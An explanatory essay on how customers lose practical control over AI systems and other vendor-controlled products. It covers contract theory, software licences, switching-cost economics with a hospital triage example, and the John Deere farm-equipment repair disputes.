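# Dependence on AI vendors and users' loss of practical control

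## Ownership, dependence and practical control

Dependence on an AI vendor means that a person, company or public body relies on an AI system that another company supplies and still controls after the sale. Economists and lawyers studied similar situations long before AI, among firms that could not switch away from their database software and farmers who could not repair their own tractors. The farmers still owned their tractors and the firms were still free to end their contracts, but both had lost practical control, which is what a customer can actually do with a system, whatever the law or the contract allows.

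An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most vendors keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a customer with suitable computers can run it without the developer's help. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's own discharge letters. An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking a scan, rather than only produce text.

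A hypothetical hospital group buys an AI assistant to summarise patient records and propose an order of urgency for people arriving at the emergency department (triage). The vendor runs the model, which it has fine-tuned on the group's notes, and the group's record system connects to it through an API. Such a purchase is plausible. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, and the institutions adopting it included Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai and HCA Healthcare, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Healthcare with US hospitals*. Hospitals can connect that product to their internal policies and care pathways, the agreed steps for treating a given condition.

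### Four abilities that come apart

A customer with full practical control of such a system could inspect it, change or repair it, refuse a change the vendor wants to make, and leave the vendor. Inspecting the system means finding out how it works and how often it goes wrong. Leaving means taking the work to another supplier or back to the customer's own staff. Practical control is not a single quantity, because a customer may have one of these abilities in full and hardly any of the others.

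Freedom to leave a vendor protects a customer only against faults that the customer can see. For example, a clinic that pays by the month for a translation service may lose nothing by leaving, because it stores nothing with the vendor and two rivals offer much the same service. But the clinic cannot inspect the model or stop the vendor from replacing it. If the service becomes slow, the clinic notices and leaves, but if it mistranslates one dosage in several thousand, nobody at the clinic knows that there is a reason to leave.

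Suppose a firm has the complete source code of its payroll system and permission to alter it, but employs nobody who could run it. The firm is entitled to inspect and repair the system but cannot do either this week. It could hire a programmer, but that would take money and time, and the delay may matter most if the system fails on pay day. A hospital that downloaded an open-weight model but had no engineers or computers to run it would be in the same position.

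The economists Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who cannot judge a proposal will tend to approve it, so the subordinate who wrote it has in effect made the decision. Their theory concerns authority within organisations, but a hospital board that must approve a vendor's update it cannot evaluate is in much the same position as that manager.

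In a town with one regulated power company, households cannot change supplier without moving or buying a generator, and they cannot repair the power station. But the company must typically open its books to a regulator and get approval before raising prices. So even though residents cannot easily leave, they have some power to inspect the company's finances and refuse price increases, which they hold jointly and through an official.

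Giving up an ability can also be sensible. Few hospitals want to repair a language model or the electronics of a scanner themselves, and a specialist will usually do the work better. Problems arise when a customer gives up more than it meant to, or finds out only later what it gave up.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Contracts can settle only some questions of control in advance, because nobody can list every situation that might arise. The economist Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work that began with this problem. In his prize lecture, he recalled asking why one firm would ever buy another when it could do business with that firm through a contract. The answer depends on what contracts leave out. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract names, and residual rights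 of control, which cover everything the contract does not mention. It defines ownership as holding the residual rights.

Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. New information then makes a further print run profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. The extra run may well happen, since both sides can gain from it, but a printer who is free to refuse can charge more for agreeing.

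Grossman and Hart turn this into a model with two dates. At date 0 two firms sign a contract, and soon afterwards each manager makes investments specific to the relationship. At date 1 it becomes clear which production decisions matter. These were too complex to write into the contract, so the owner of each asset has the right to make them. The firms can still bargain at that point. The model assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that both sides know the same facts, so they always reach the efficient decision, given the investments already made. Ownership changes how they divide the gains. A manager who expects a poor share at date 1 has less reason to invest at date 0, and this distortion of investment is the harm done by giving ownership to the wrong firm. An owner cannot promise to intervene only when it would help, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could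 specify beforehand.

In the hospital group's case, the AI model plays the role of the printing press. Suppose the contract covers price, hours of service and confidentiality, but does not specify which version of the model ranks the patients. The vendor then finishes a new version that treats chest pain differently, and the vendor decides whether the group gets it. Meanwhile, the group has retrained its nurses and rewritten its procedures around the old version, and much of that work would be of little use with another supplier. One assumption of Grossman and Hart's theory fits this case badly, because the group does not know what the vendor knows about the new version. Grossman and Hart touch on this in a footnote, where they allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case the right to inspect the model also belongs to its owner.

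Economists have disputed the theory. VoxEU, an economics site, reported that nearly all of Hart's work in the years around the prize ignored residual control because of a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argue, roughly, that parties who can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them can write a contract sophisticated enough to make its gaps harmless, even if they cannot describe the outcomes themselves. This is a serious problem for a theory of why firms exist, but much less of a problem for the simpler observation that somebody has to decide what happens when a real contract does not cover a situation, since hospitals do not sign the sophisticated contracts that the critique requires.

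Software licences let the vendor keep an owner's control over a program even after the customer has paid. Someone who buys a printing press gets every right over it except those the seller holds back, whereas a licensee gets only the rights the licence lists. One example is *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Timothy Vernor bought used copies of Autodesk's design program AutoCAD from a firm that had upgraded to a newer version, and offered them on eBay. Autodesk's licences kept title to every copy with the company, restricted transfers, and barred customers from modifying or reverse-engineering the software. They also required customers who upgraded to destroy the old version. The court held that Autodesk's customers were licensees who had never owned their copies, even though they could keep the discs indefinitely. Vernor therefore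 could not rely on the rule that allows the owner of a copy to resell it.

European law gives the buyer more protection. Oracle, the database company, tried to stop a German dealer from reselling used licences for its software. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated a paid licence of unlimited duration as a sale of the copy, so Oracle could not oppose its resale even where the licence prohibited any transfer (*An author of software cannot oppose the resale of his ‘used’ licences*, 2012). The first customer must make its own copy unusable when it resells, and may not split a licence to sell the part it doesn't need. This reasoning depends on the customer having a copy that it may use indefinitely. A hospital that uses a model through an API has no copy of it, and its right to use the service ends with the contract.

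Under its May 2025 business terms, OpenAI kept the residual rights in its service. Customers owned the output the model produced for them but had only a limited right to use the service, and they could not reverse-engineer it. OpenAI could update the service as it saw fit. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI would notify the customer, who then had five business days to decide whether to terminate, on thirty days' notice. The customer had no right to keep the old version. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, records a newer agreement in force from January 1, 2026. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate, and health customers sign a further OpenAI addendum before they use patient data, but these special contracts also have gaps.

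### Leaving, complaining and being stuck

If the remedy for a bad change is to leave the vendor, much depends on whether the customer can. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, named the two main responses to a worsening product, and social scientists still use his terms. Exit means that the customer stops buying or goes to a competitor. Voice means any attempt to get the product improved while staying, such as calling the account manager or running a public campaign. A vendor has more reason to listen to a customer who could plausibly leave, but customers who can leave easily often do not complain.

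There is good evidence that people speak up when a service gets worse. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021), in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, studied 4 million tweets to or about US airlines and found that voice increased when quality deteriorated. But exit and voice both depend on users being able to tell that quality has fallen, and airlines are a favourable case because a passenger stuck at the gate knows that the flight is late. A hospital that cannot tell that its triage has become less accurate has no reason to complain or look elsewhere.

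Dependence, lock-in and monopoly are easily confused. A customer depends on a product if it would suffer serious harm without it. Hospitals depend on oxygen, but where several firms deliver the same gas to the same fittings, a hospital can change suppliers without much trouble. A customer is locked in when its switching costs, meaning everything it must spend, redo or give up to change suppliers, exceed what it would gain by changing. By this definition even a contented customer is locked in, since it would gain nothing by leaving. Lock-in begins to hurt the customer when the service gets worse, or a rival offers a better one, and the customer still has to stay.

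A monopoly exists when only one firm sells a product, but a customer can depend on a vendor that has competitors. The hospital group might choose its vendor from five bidders and find itself locked in three years later, even though the other four are still in the market. A monopoly can also exist without dependence, as when only one firm makes a gadget that nobody needs. One reason to keep the terms apart is that a competition authority that only counted vendors would see no problem in the hospital group's market.

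### Power that the vendor does not use

Vendors have reputations to protect, and most updates are improvements, but the republican tradition in political philosophy holds that a power matters even when it is not used. Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading modern defender, describes freedom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when somebody else can interfere in their life more or less at will and with impunity, even if the interference never comes. The standard example is a slave who has a kindly master and goes unpunished for years but is still not free. Critics such as Robert Goodin and Ian Carter reply that this is a roundabout way of talking about how secure people are against interference. The later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that, for Pettit, the source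 of that security matters. On this view, a good-natured master is unlikely to interfere but still has the power to, and the remedy is to reduce either that power or the dependence on it.

Republicans object only to arbitrary power, but they disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some say power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Others require that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. The town's power company could pass the rule-based test if the regulator does its job, but it would pass the democratic test only if residents have a real say over the regulator. On either account, little controls the vendor's freedom to update the triage model except the customer's freedom to leave. Pettit does not think that markets as such involve domination, and even a vendor with sweeping powers has little control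 over a customer who can easily leave.

In *We are turning into subscription slaves* (2025), the political philosopher Gwilym David Blunt applies the idea to consumer technology. Blunt argues that subscriptions replace ownership of a good with permission to use it, on terms the company can change without the user's agreement. The word "slaves" is a poor description of a hospital group, which has lawyers and chose to sign the contract. It is slightly less strained for the patients, who never saw the contract and whose place in the queue depends on the model.

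When the group signs, it already cannot inspect or repair the model, and it can refuse an update only by giving up the service. It can still leave easily, because the nurses remember the old triage procedure and the records are all in the group's own system. Some years later, leaving may no longer be easy. Which of these four abilities does the group lose, when, and how?

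## Switching costs: why leaving gets harder with use

The hospital group loses the ability to leave simply by using the system. Nurses learn it, engineers connect other software to it, and after a few years it would be expensive to replace. Economists have modelled this process since the 1980s, and in many of their models a vendor first attracts customers with low prices and later charges them more. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, surveys the choice such a vendor faces whenever it sets a price. A low price wins customers who will be profitable later, while a high price brings in more money now from those who are already locked in.

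A vendor's choice between the two depends partly on how much it values future profits. When interest rates are high, future profits are worth less today, so harvesting becomes more attractive. A shortage of cash has the same effect. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, the draft of a handbook chapter published in 2007, cite Chevalier and Scharfstein's finding that during recessions the supermarket chains under most financial strain raised their prices relative to other chains. A vendor may therefore start harvesting for reasons unrelated to the customer.

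### Kinds of switching cost

Many of the hospital group's switching costs would be investments in one vendor that it would have to repeat for the next, as Farrell and Klemperer describe. Some switching costs are contractual, such as paying a fee for ending the agreement early or losing a loyalty discount. Others are technical, since the group's record system sends requests in the format that the vendor's API requires, and engineers would have to rewrite and retest those connections. Nurses and doctors would need retraining. The group might also lose data, such as staff corrections to the model's rankings, if the vendor stores them and does not hand them over. The move is also risky, because for some weeks the emergency department would rely on a system that nobody there knows well.

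These costs change differently over time. A termination fee matters less as the contract nears its end. Retraining costs probably rise quickly in the first few months and then level off, since a nurse only has to learn the screens once. Stored data and connections to other software can keep accumulating for as long as the group uses the service.

Switching costs also differ in whether they recur with every move. A nurse who has learned two systems can go back to the first without new training, but the group would have to pay to move its records each time. A termination fee only transfers money from the customer to the vendor, whereas retraining uses up working hours.

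Switching costs seldom appear in anyone's accounts, so economists usually infer them from what buyers do. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Greenstein (1993), which found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s were likely to choose their existing vendor again, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons that vendor might have suited them. Shum (1999) estimated that households changing their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the change cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any of the brands. That cost is hard to explain except as habit. As Farrell and Klemperer point out, both estimates are weakened by treating buyers as if they thought only about the present purchase.

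### A two-year example

The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's chapter has two identical vendors and one customer, who needs a service for two years. Neither vendor can commit in year one to a price for year two. Suppose supplying the service costs either vendor 100 a year, and after a year of use the customer would have to spend 60 to change vendors.

In year two the rival can offer the service at its own cost of 100, but switching costs another 60, so leaving would cost the customer 160. The current vendor can charge just under 160 and keep the customer, at a profit of almost 60. Both vendors know this in year one, when neither has the customer yet, so each is willing to lose up to 60 to win the contract, and they bid the first year's price down to 40. The customer pays 40 and then 160, for a total of 200, which is what it would have paid at 100 a year with no switching cost.

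With a yearly cost *c* and a switching cost *s*, the price is *c* − *s* in year one and *c* + *s* in year two, which add up to 2*c* however large *s* is. This holds even if the customer does not foresee the second price, because the vendors foresee it and compete for the profit. So a high price in year two does not by itself prove that the customer got a bad deal, nor does a price below cost in year one prove that the vendor was trying to drive its rival out of business.

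The result rests on some strong assumptions. The model leaves out interest, the customer must value the service at more than 160 a year, and the vendors must predict the switching cost correctly. Suppose both sides expect a switching cost of 60 but it turns out to be 200, perhaps because another company buys the vendor and withdraws the tool that customers used to export their records. The first year's price is still 40, because the vendors bid expecting 60. In the second year the current vendor can charge just under 300, if the service is still worth that much to the customer, which brings the two-year total to just under 340.

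| Switching cost | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 60, as expected | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| 200, when both sides expected 60 | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| 200, as expected | −100 | 300 | 200 |

The last row shows that full compensation would have required a vendor to pay the customer 100 to sign up. Competing vendors would have bid up to that amount if they had foreseen a switching cost of 200. Vendors have good reason to avoid such offers, because a very low introductory price attracts people who take the offer and never buy anything afterwards. Farrell and Klemperer add that vendors may instead spend their expected profits on advertising and marketing. Competition then still uses up the profits, but the customer does not get the money.

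Before the sale, the vendor's reputation may have protected the customer. A vendor that wants to keep signing new customers has a reason to treat its old ones well, and it can choose to charge both the same price. A new owner may care less about that reputation. But a change of ownership does not always lead to harvesting. In *Consumer Inertia and Market Power*, MacKay and Remer modelled a hypothetical merger of petrol retailers and found that customers' inertia can limit how far prices rise after rivals merge. The result depended largely on whether the merged company kept its brands separate. Their model combines two competitors without changing the switching cost. This differs from a sale after which the new owner makes leaving harder, as many customers of the software company VMware felt Broadcom did after buying it in 2023.

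### How lock-in builds up

In the two-year example the whole switching cost appears at once, but for most customers it builds up gradually. Suppose a rival's service would be worth 40 a year more to a customer than its current one. The customer looks three years ahead when deciding whether to switch, so moving would bring a gain of 120. Suppose also that each year of use adds 50 to the switching cost.

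After one year, leaving costs 50, so the customer would still gain 70 by moving. After two years, leaving costs 100 and the net gain falls to 20. After three years, leaving costs 150, which is 30 more than the customer would gain, so the customer is locked in. If the switching cost grows evenly, it passes the 120 gain from moving, without any particular event to mark the change, about five months into the third year.

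The customer never made a decision that looked like a long-term commitment. It signed for one year, then renewed twice for a year each time. Each year added only 50 to the cost of leaving, far less than the 120 at stake. The rival would have needed an advantage of about 17 a year to win the customer after the first year, but by the end of the third it needed more than 50 a year.

How soon a customer is locked in depends on how far ahead it looks. A department head who considers only this year's budget counts a gain of 40, and so is locked in before the first year ends. An organisation that counts five years of gains, 200 in all, could leave without loss until the end of the fourth year. The growth of the switching cost matters just as much. If the cost levelled off at 100, this rival could still win the customer after ten years.

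The customer stood to gain 70 by leaving after the first year. It may have stayed because the better service did not exist yet, because nobody had compared the two, or because it meant to move and put it off. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) analyses consumers who procrastinate like this, and predicts that they often fail to switch to better options after signing up and so do little to hold down the prices they pay. A hospital group's purchasing department ought to help, but it too can easily postpone replacing a system that works tolerably well.

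### Do switching costs really harm customers?

Economists disagree about how often switching costs leave customers worse off. Much depends on what buyers expect. Buyers who look ahead can demand a discount before they commit, but in the model in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer 1987), their foresight also gives vendors less reason to offer one. These buyers know that a vendor with a large market share will charge more later, so a low price today attracts fewer of them. Prices in the model are still lower at the start than later on, but the early discount need not make up for the later prices. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them, though they accept that the theory does not settle the matter.

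The most direct challenge to that conclusion came from *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006). In the paper's model, a shopper is loyal to the brand she bought last and gives something up if she buys another, but her tastes vary between purchases, so she sometimes switches anyway. As the switching cost increased from zero, the average price she paid first fell and then rose. Sellers in the model plan ahead, so they cut prices to win customers they expect to come back. When switching costs are modest, this can outweigh the temptation to overcharge customers who are already loyal. When the sellers were made to ignore the future, prices rose from the start.

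They then estimated switching costs from records of what households paid for refrigerated orange juice and margarine. The estimates ranged from 15 to 60 per cent of the product's price. Simulated prices were lower with switching costs of that size than with none, and they stayed lower when the researchers multiplied the switching costs several times over. In the version published in 2009, *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, simulated prices were up to 18 per cent lower.

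This is a good reason not to assume that every switching cost raises prices, but it is less reassuring for a hospital. Someone who buys a new margarine can go back to the old one next week, whereas moving a triage system might cost the group more than a year's fees. Even in this model, prices rise once switching costs are large enough. Sellers in the model also choose only their prices, and product quality stays fixed, so the model cannot show what happens when a vendor lets its service get worse.

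Telephone services offer some evidence from real prices. US businesses once had to give up their toll-free numbers if they changed phone companies. Viard, whose work Farrell and Klemperer cite, found that the largest company cut its prices substantially after businesses could keep their numbers. In that market, lower switching costs went together with lower prices, the opposite of what the orange juice simulations would suggest.

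The number and size of the vendors may explain part of the disagreement. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, by Fabra and Garcia, models a market with two vendors, in which the larger one charges more and gradually loses customers to the smaller one. Switching costs slow this shift and, if the vendors are very unequal in size, raise prices in the short run. Once the two are of similar size, switching costs make them compete harder. Fabra and Garcia conclude that switching costs should worry policymakers only in concentrated markets.

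Competition for new buyers may do little for existing customers. *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) finds that a vendor with existing customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Switching costs can therefore encourage new companies to enter the market, because the established vendor isn't competing for new buyers. A hospital buying its first triage system would then find eager bidders, but one in its fourth year with the established vendor couldn't accept the same bids without paying to switch.

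Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt some of the best-known examples of lock-in, the most famous of which is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became dominant through small historical accidents and survived even though a rival layout, Dvorak, was better. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Farrell and Klemperer think a modest version of David's claim could still hold, since many people believe that Dvorak is better and new typists still learn QWERTY. They point out that if Dvorak's advantage is only a few per cent, a trained typist may be right not to retrain.

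Five years later, *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) generalized the argument. An early choice can have lasting effects and still be a good one, or it can turn out badly because of something nobody could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known better and done something about it, and they doubt that this happens often.

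That is a useful warning against treating every long-lived product as a trap. But a customer can lose practical control without any such failure. The customer who paid 340 in the two-year example made a sensible choice given what it knew, and the trained typist is right to keep the old keyboard. Staying is now the best option for both, so a vendor whose customers are in that position has less to fear from their complaints. Liebowitz and Margolis mostly ask whether whole markets end up with the wrong product. Their evidence on keyboards has little bearing on the narrower question of whether one hospital can still afford to leave one vendor.

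Sometimes, though, a customer's switching cost depends on what others have chosen. Railway companies nearly always built new lines to the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers preferred another, according to *path dependence*, an entry in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history. They were then reluctant to convert a line unless their neighbours did the same. The hospital group would be in a similar position if the region's ambulance services and clinics had all connected their software to the same triage system. To switch, it would have to persuade them to move too, or pay for a connection between the old system and the new one.

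### Terms that nobody priced

An early discount can make up for a high price later because whatever the customer overpays in year two, the vendor gains, so competing vendors can hand the same amount back in advance. A discount does not make up in the same way for losing the right to inspect the system or to get notice before it changes. Suppose a vendor saves 5 a year by not warning its customers about changes, and unannounced changes cost the hospital group 30 a year in confusion and mistakes. However hard the vendors compete, they will cut their prices by at most 5 in return for leaving the warnings out, since that is all they gain.

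If the group knew in advance what notice of changes was worth, it could ask for it and pay the extra 5. But a hospital buying its first AI triage system does not know which changes will matter, so it may not ask, and the vendor has no reason to raise the subject. The vendor then decides whether to give notice, as with the extra print run in Grossman and Hart's example. By the third year, the group may have learned that notice is worth 30 to it, but by then only its current vendor can provide it, and the vendor can ask for nearly the full 30.

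Farrell and Klemperer note that a vendor can exploit locked-in customers through poor quality just as well as through high prices. *Optimal Contracts with Lock-In* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1989) studies buyers who must pay to set up a relationship with a seller whose quality they cannot prove to a court or other outsider. If the buyer's set-up cost is observable, the two sides can still reach the best possible outcome, even without a long contract. If it is not, buyers may be stuck with poor quality, or they may get good quality but switch more than is worthwhile. The hospital group is in a worse position than these buyers because it may be unable to tell how good the model is even for its own purposes. If it has ruled out leaving, it may not try very hard to find out.

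A contract that covers only the price can leave the group worse off. Suppose the group negotiates a price freeze, which stops the vendor from collecting an extra 60 in year two. The vendor might instead save 60 by running a smaller, cheaper model whose mistakes cost the group 100, so the group would have been better off paying the extra 60. Farrell and Shapiro call this the principle of negative protection: a customer who is going to lose something anyway is better off losing it in the least wasteful way, which a partial contract can rule out. A price freeze is still worth having if the group can check the quality of the service or if the vendor cannot easily reduce it. Neither condition holds for a model that the vendor runs on its own machines and may replace at will.

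The people who benefit from the discount may also be different from those who are worse off later. Farrell and Klemperer mention Napp Pharmaceutical, which supplied British hospitals at less than a tenth of the price it charged in the "follow-on" market outside them. Until the regulator limited the outside price to five times the hospital price, the hospitals got the low price and others paid for it. With a triage system, the first-year saving goes into the hospital group's budget, not to a patient who waits too long in the third year after an unannounced change.

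## Software locks: the farm-equipment repair disputes

A software lock can remove an ability on the day of purchase, whereas the hospital group loses its ability to leave gradually, through years of use. The lock is a technical barrier, often backed by law or contract, that reserves some of a product's functions for the vendor or firms it approves. The best-known example is John Deere (Deere & Company), the American maker of tractors and harvesters. Deere's customers own their machines, keep them on their own property and often know how to repair them, but for years they could not finish certain repairs without an authorised dealer.

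### The last step of a repair

Small computers called electronic control units, or controllers, run a modern tractor's engine, transmission and hydraulics. When a sensor reading falls outside the expected range, a controller stores a fault code and may cut the engine's power.

When a controller fails in a combine during harvest, the farmer first has to identify the faulty part by reading the codes and running tests, such as telling the machine to open a valve and checking that it does. The farmer can then buy and install a new controller, but it will not work until someone loads the right software onto it, pairs it with the other electronics and, in some cases, calibrates it. According to *High Availability Farming* (2022), by the advocacy group Repair.org, a farmer could buy the part, the tools to fit it and every diagnostic subscription on offer, but only a dealer's technician could activate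 the part, using software that Deere produced for that machine's serial number.

Technicians made electronic repairs to Deere equipment with Service ADVISOR, a Deere program that connects to the machine. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and five states sued Deere for giving the full version only to its dealers. According to the FTC, no other company makes a tool that can carry out every electronic repair on a Deere machine.

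Waiting for a dealer can cost more than the repair. In *John Deere Has Been Violating the Clean Air Act by Restricting Repair*, iFixit, which sells repair tools and campaigns for repair rights, says a single Deere dealership served 2,300 farms in Delaware. A dairy farm that cannot run its machinery may also lose milk. The Bullvine's *Deere’s $48 Billion DEF Repair Trap* (2026) estimated that one missed milking costs a farm with 500 cows roughly $2,900 to $3,850 in revenue.

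Deere loosened the lock in stages before any court required it to. In 2022 it began selling a customer version of Service ADVISOR directly to farmers, but this version was expensive and allowed only limited calibrations, according to Modern Farmer's *John Deere to Sell Diagnostic Software Directly to Farmers* (2022). In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation. Deere promised access to tools, software and documentation, and the Farm Bureau agreed not to support repair laws that went further. The agreement covered the codes and data needed to activate equipment, and iFixit's *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair* said this would solve farmers' biggest complaint if Deere kept its word. A month later, U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Service Obstructor* (2023) found that the dealers' version of Service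 ADVISOR still offered more diagnostic information and more functions than the customer version.

### Permission without a tool

Copyright law adds a legal barrier to the technical one. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly thinking of works such as films and music, but the software in a tractor's controller is also a copyrighted work. A farmer who bypassed the lock on her own tractor could therefore violate the law, even if she copied nothing and only wanted to start the engine.

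The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2015 the Librarian allowed owners of cars, tractors and other land vehicles to bypass locks for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification, starting a year later. Deere had opposed this, telling the Copyright Office that the buyer of a vehicle receives an implied licence to operate its software for the life of the vehicle. Timothy Vernor lost the AutoCAD case on a similar distinction between owning a copy of software and having permission to use it. In 2018 the Librarian widened the exemption to let other people do the work for the owner, and later renewals have kept it in force.

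The exemption lets a farmer bypass the software lock on her own tractor, but a company that sold her a tool for doing so would risk a lawsuit. Section 1201 bans the trade in such tools separately, and the Librarian has no power to lift that ban. This limits the exemption's usefulness, because very few farmers could make their own tools. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2022, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed how to take full control of a Deere touchscreen console, using a method that involved working directly on the circuit board.

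Even someone with that much skill could not complete the repair by breaking the lock. Doing so gives access to the software already in a machine, but a new controller needs a file that it does not yet contain, and the exemption does not oblige Deere to supply it. Jason Koebler reported for Vice in 2017 that some farmers had turned to the black market, using cracked copies of Deere's programs that came from eastern Europe and were traded on online forums. The firm with the payroll system could at least have hired a programmer to exercise its rights, but a farmer who has an exemption and lacks the file can lawfully get it only from the vendor.

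Software can also stop a machine from a distance. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They sent some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, and found on arrival that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed businessman in the area, said the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the protection. The episode suggests that having a tractor no longer guarantees that it will start, though it is no evidence that Deere would disable a paying customer's machine, and most owners would be glad of such a lock if thieves took their tractor. Pettit's account of domination is about this kind of power, held but unused.

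### Deere's case for the lock

John Deere argues that the lock affects very few repairs. In a document submitted to North Carolina's legislature, it said that less than 2 per cent of repairs need any reprogramming. Its latest combine had more than 5,000 different parts, of which about 25 needed reprogramming. Deere argued that a dealer had to be involved with those parts to make sure the machine still met emissions and safety standards.

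If that figure is right, a farm with 50 repairs a year would run into the lock about once a year. But one locked step holds up the whole job, and the figure leaves out repairs where the farmer could fit the part but not diagnose the fault. The lock may also affect repairs that need no reprogramming. According to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC's complaint alleged that the restrictions steered those repairs to dealers too. A farmer who hauls a combine to the dealership for the one job she cannot do may well have the dealer do four others while it is there. The lock would then have sent five of her 50 repairs to the dealer, or 10 per cent.

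The safety argument is stronger against some kinds of access than others. Modern Farmer reported that Jahmy Hindman, then Deere's chief technology officer, worried that users could lose control of their machines if they made certain changes to the software. A combine weighs many tonnes, so this is a serious concern when people rewrite the steering program, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a farmer from loading Deere's own unaltered software onto a genuine Deere part. In *Nixing the Fix*, its 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications. The report mostly covered consumer products such as phones and cars, so it applies only indirectly to heavy machinery.

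Emissions controls were a more specific problem. Diesel tractors inject a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. If the system detects a fault, the software cuts the engine's power, which regulators call an inducement and farmers call limp mode. US law forbids tampering with emissions controls, and a tool that overrode the power cut could let an owner run the tractor indefinitely without working controls. But a failed sensor can also trigger the power cut, and a farmer who has replaced the sensor still needs to restore the engine's power.

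Campaigners replied that environmental rules had never reserved this work for dealers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required Deere to state in its manuals that owners could take emissions repairs to a shop or person of their choice. Agri-Pulse's *John Deere added repair language to manuals to meet EPA requirements* drew on emails showing that Deere had planned to put "qualified" before "repair shop" and later dropped it. The word still appeared in at least 35 of Deere's manuals. Repair.org and PIRG asked the EPA to investigate whether Deere had misrepresented its machines, since the software seemed to rule out the choice described in the manuals.

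On February 2, 2026, the EPA settled part of the argument with guidance that allows temporary overrides during a repair. Deere welcomed the guidance in *Why EPA Guidance Matters for Farmers and Equipment Owners*, where Denver Caldwell, a company vice president, said it allowed exactly what Deere had hoped to provide. The company also promised an override for March. In April, The Bullvine found that dealers' documents still listed the override among the functions that customers did not get. The same month, the Iowa radio station KXEL carried Deere's announcement that farmers could now use it. Deere may have been sincerely worried about the law, but removing the legal obstacle did not immediately give every farmer a working tool.

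### Could buyers have seen it coming?

Competition between tractor makers protects farmers less well when they can't estimate repair costs before buying. Defenders of repair restrictions often argue that a maker that overcharges for repairs will lose sales, because farmers can buy another make. But suppose one maker sells a tractor for $300,000 that will need $40,000 of repairs over its life, while a rival sells a similar one for $290,000 but restricts repairs, so that they will cost $80,000. A buyer who can work out the totals will choose the first tractor, at $340,000 rather than $370,000, but one who can compare only sticker prices will choose the second.

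The US Supreme Court considered this argument in *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak sold photocopiers and had stopped supplying parts to the independent firms that serviced them. It argued that competition in the photocopier market made it impossible to exploit customers over repairs. The majority replied that buyers may not be able to predict the lifetime cost of complicated equipment, which depends on future breakdowns, parts prices and lost working time. Existing owners may also find it too expensive to switch. The court therefore let the case go to trial. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that many makers of durable goods share whatever power Kodak had over its own customers, and that competition for new buyers would keep that power in check.

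Competition among sellers matters as well as buyers' foresight. If several tractor makers each expected to earn an extra $40,000 from locked repairs, they might cut tractor prices to win customers until that extra money was gone, just as the vendors in the two-year example bid down their first-year price. But this would require strong competition for new customers, and it would not help a farmer who bought before the maker tightened its rules. Several lower courts have since limited *Kodak* to cases like that farmer's, where the seller changes its policy after customers are committed.

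In June 2025, Judge Iain Johnston of the federal court in Rockford, Illinois, refused Deere's request to end the FTC's case before trial, as OPE+'s *U.S. District Judge rejects Deere’s motion to end FTC lawsuit on right-to-repair* (2025) reported. Relying on *Kodak*, he reasoned that competition between tractor makers does not necessarily hold down lifetime repair costs if farmers cannot foresee those costs when they buy. A judge assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so Johnston did not decide whether farmers can foresee the costs. The answer is not obvious, because many farmers have bought tractors for decades and know their dealers' reputations well. But even an experienced buyer cannot know which controller will fail in the ninth year or what Deere's policy on repair software will be by then.

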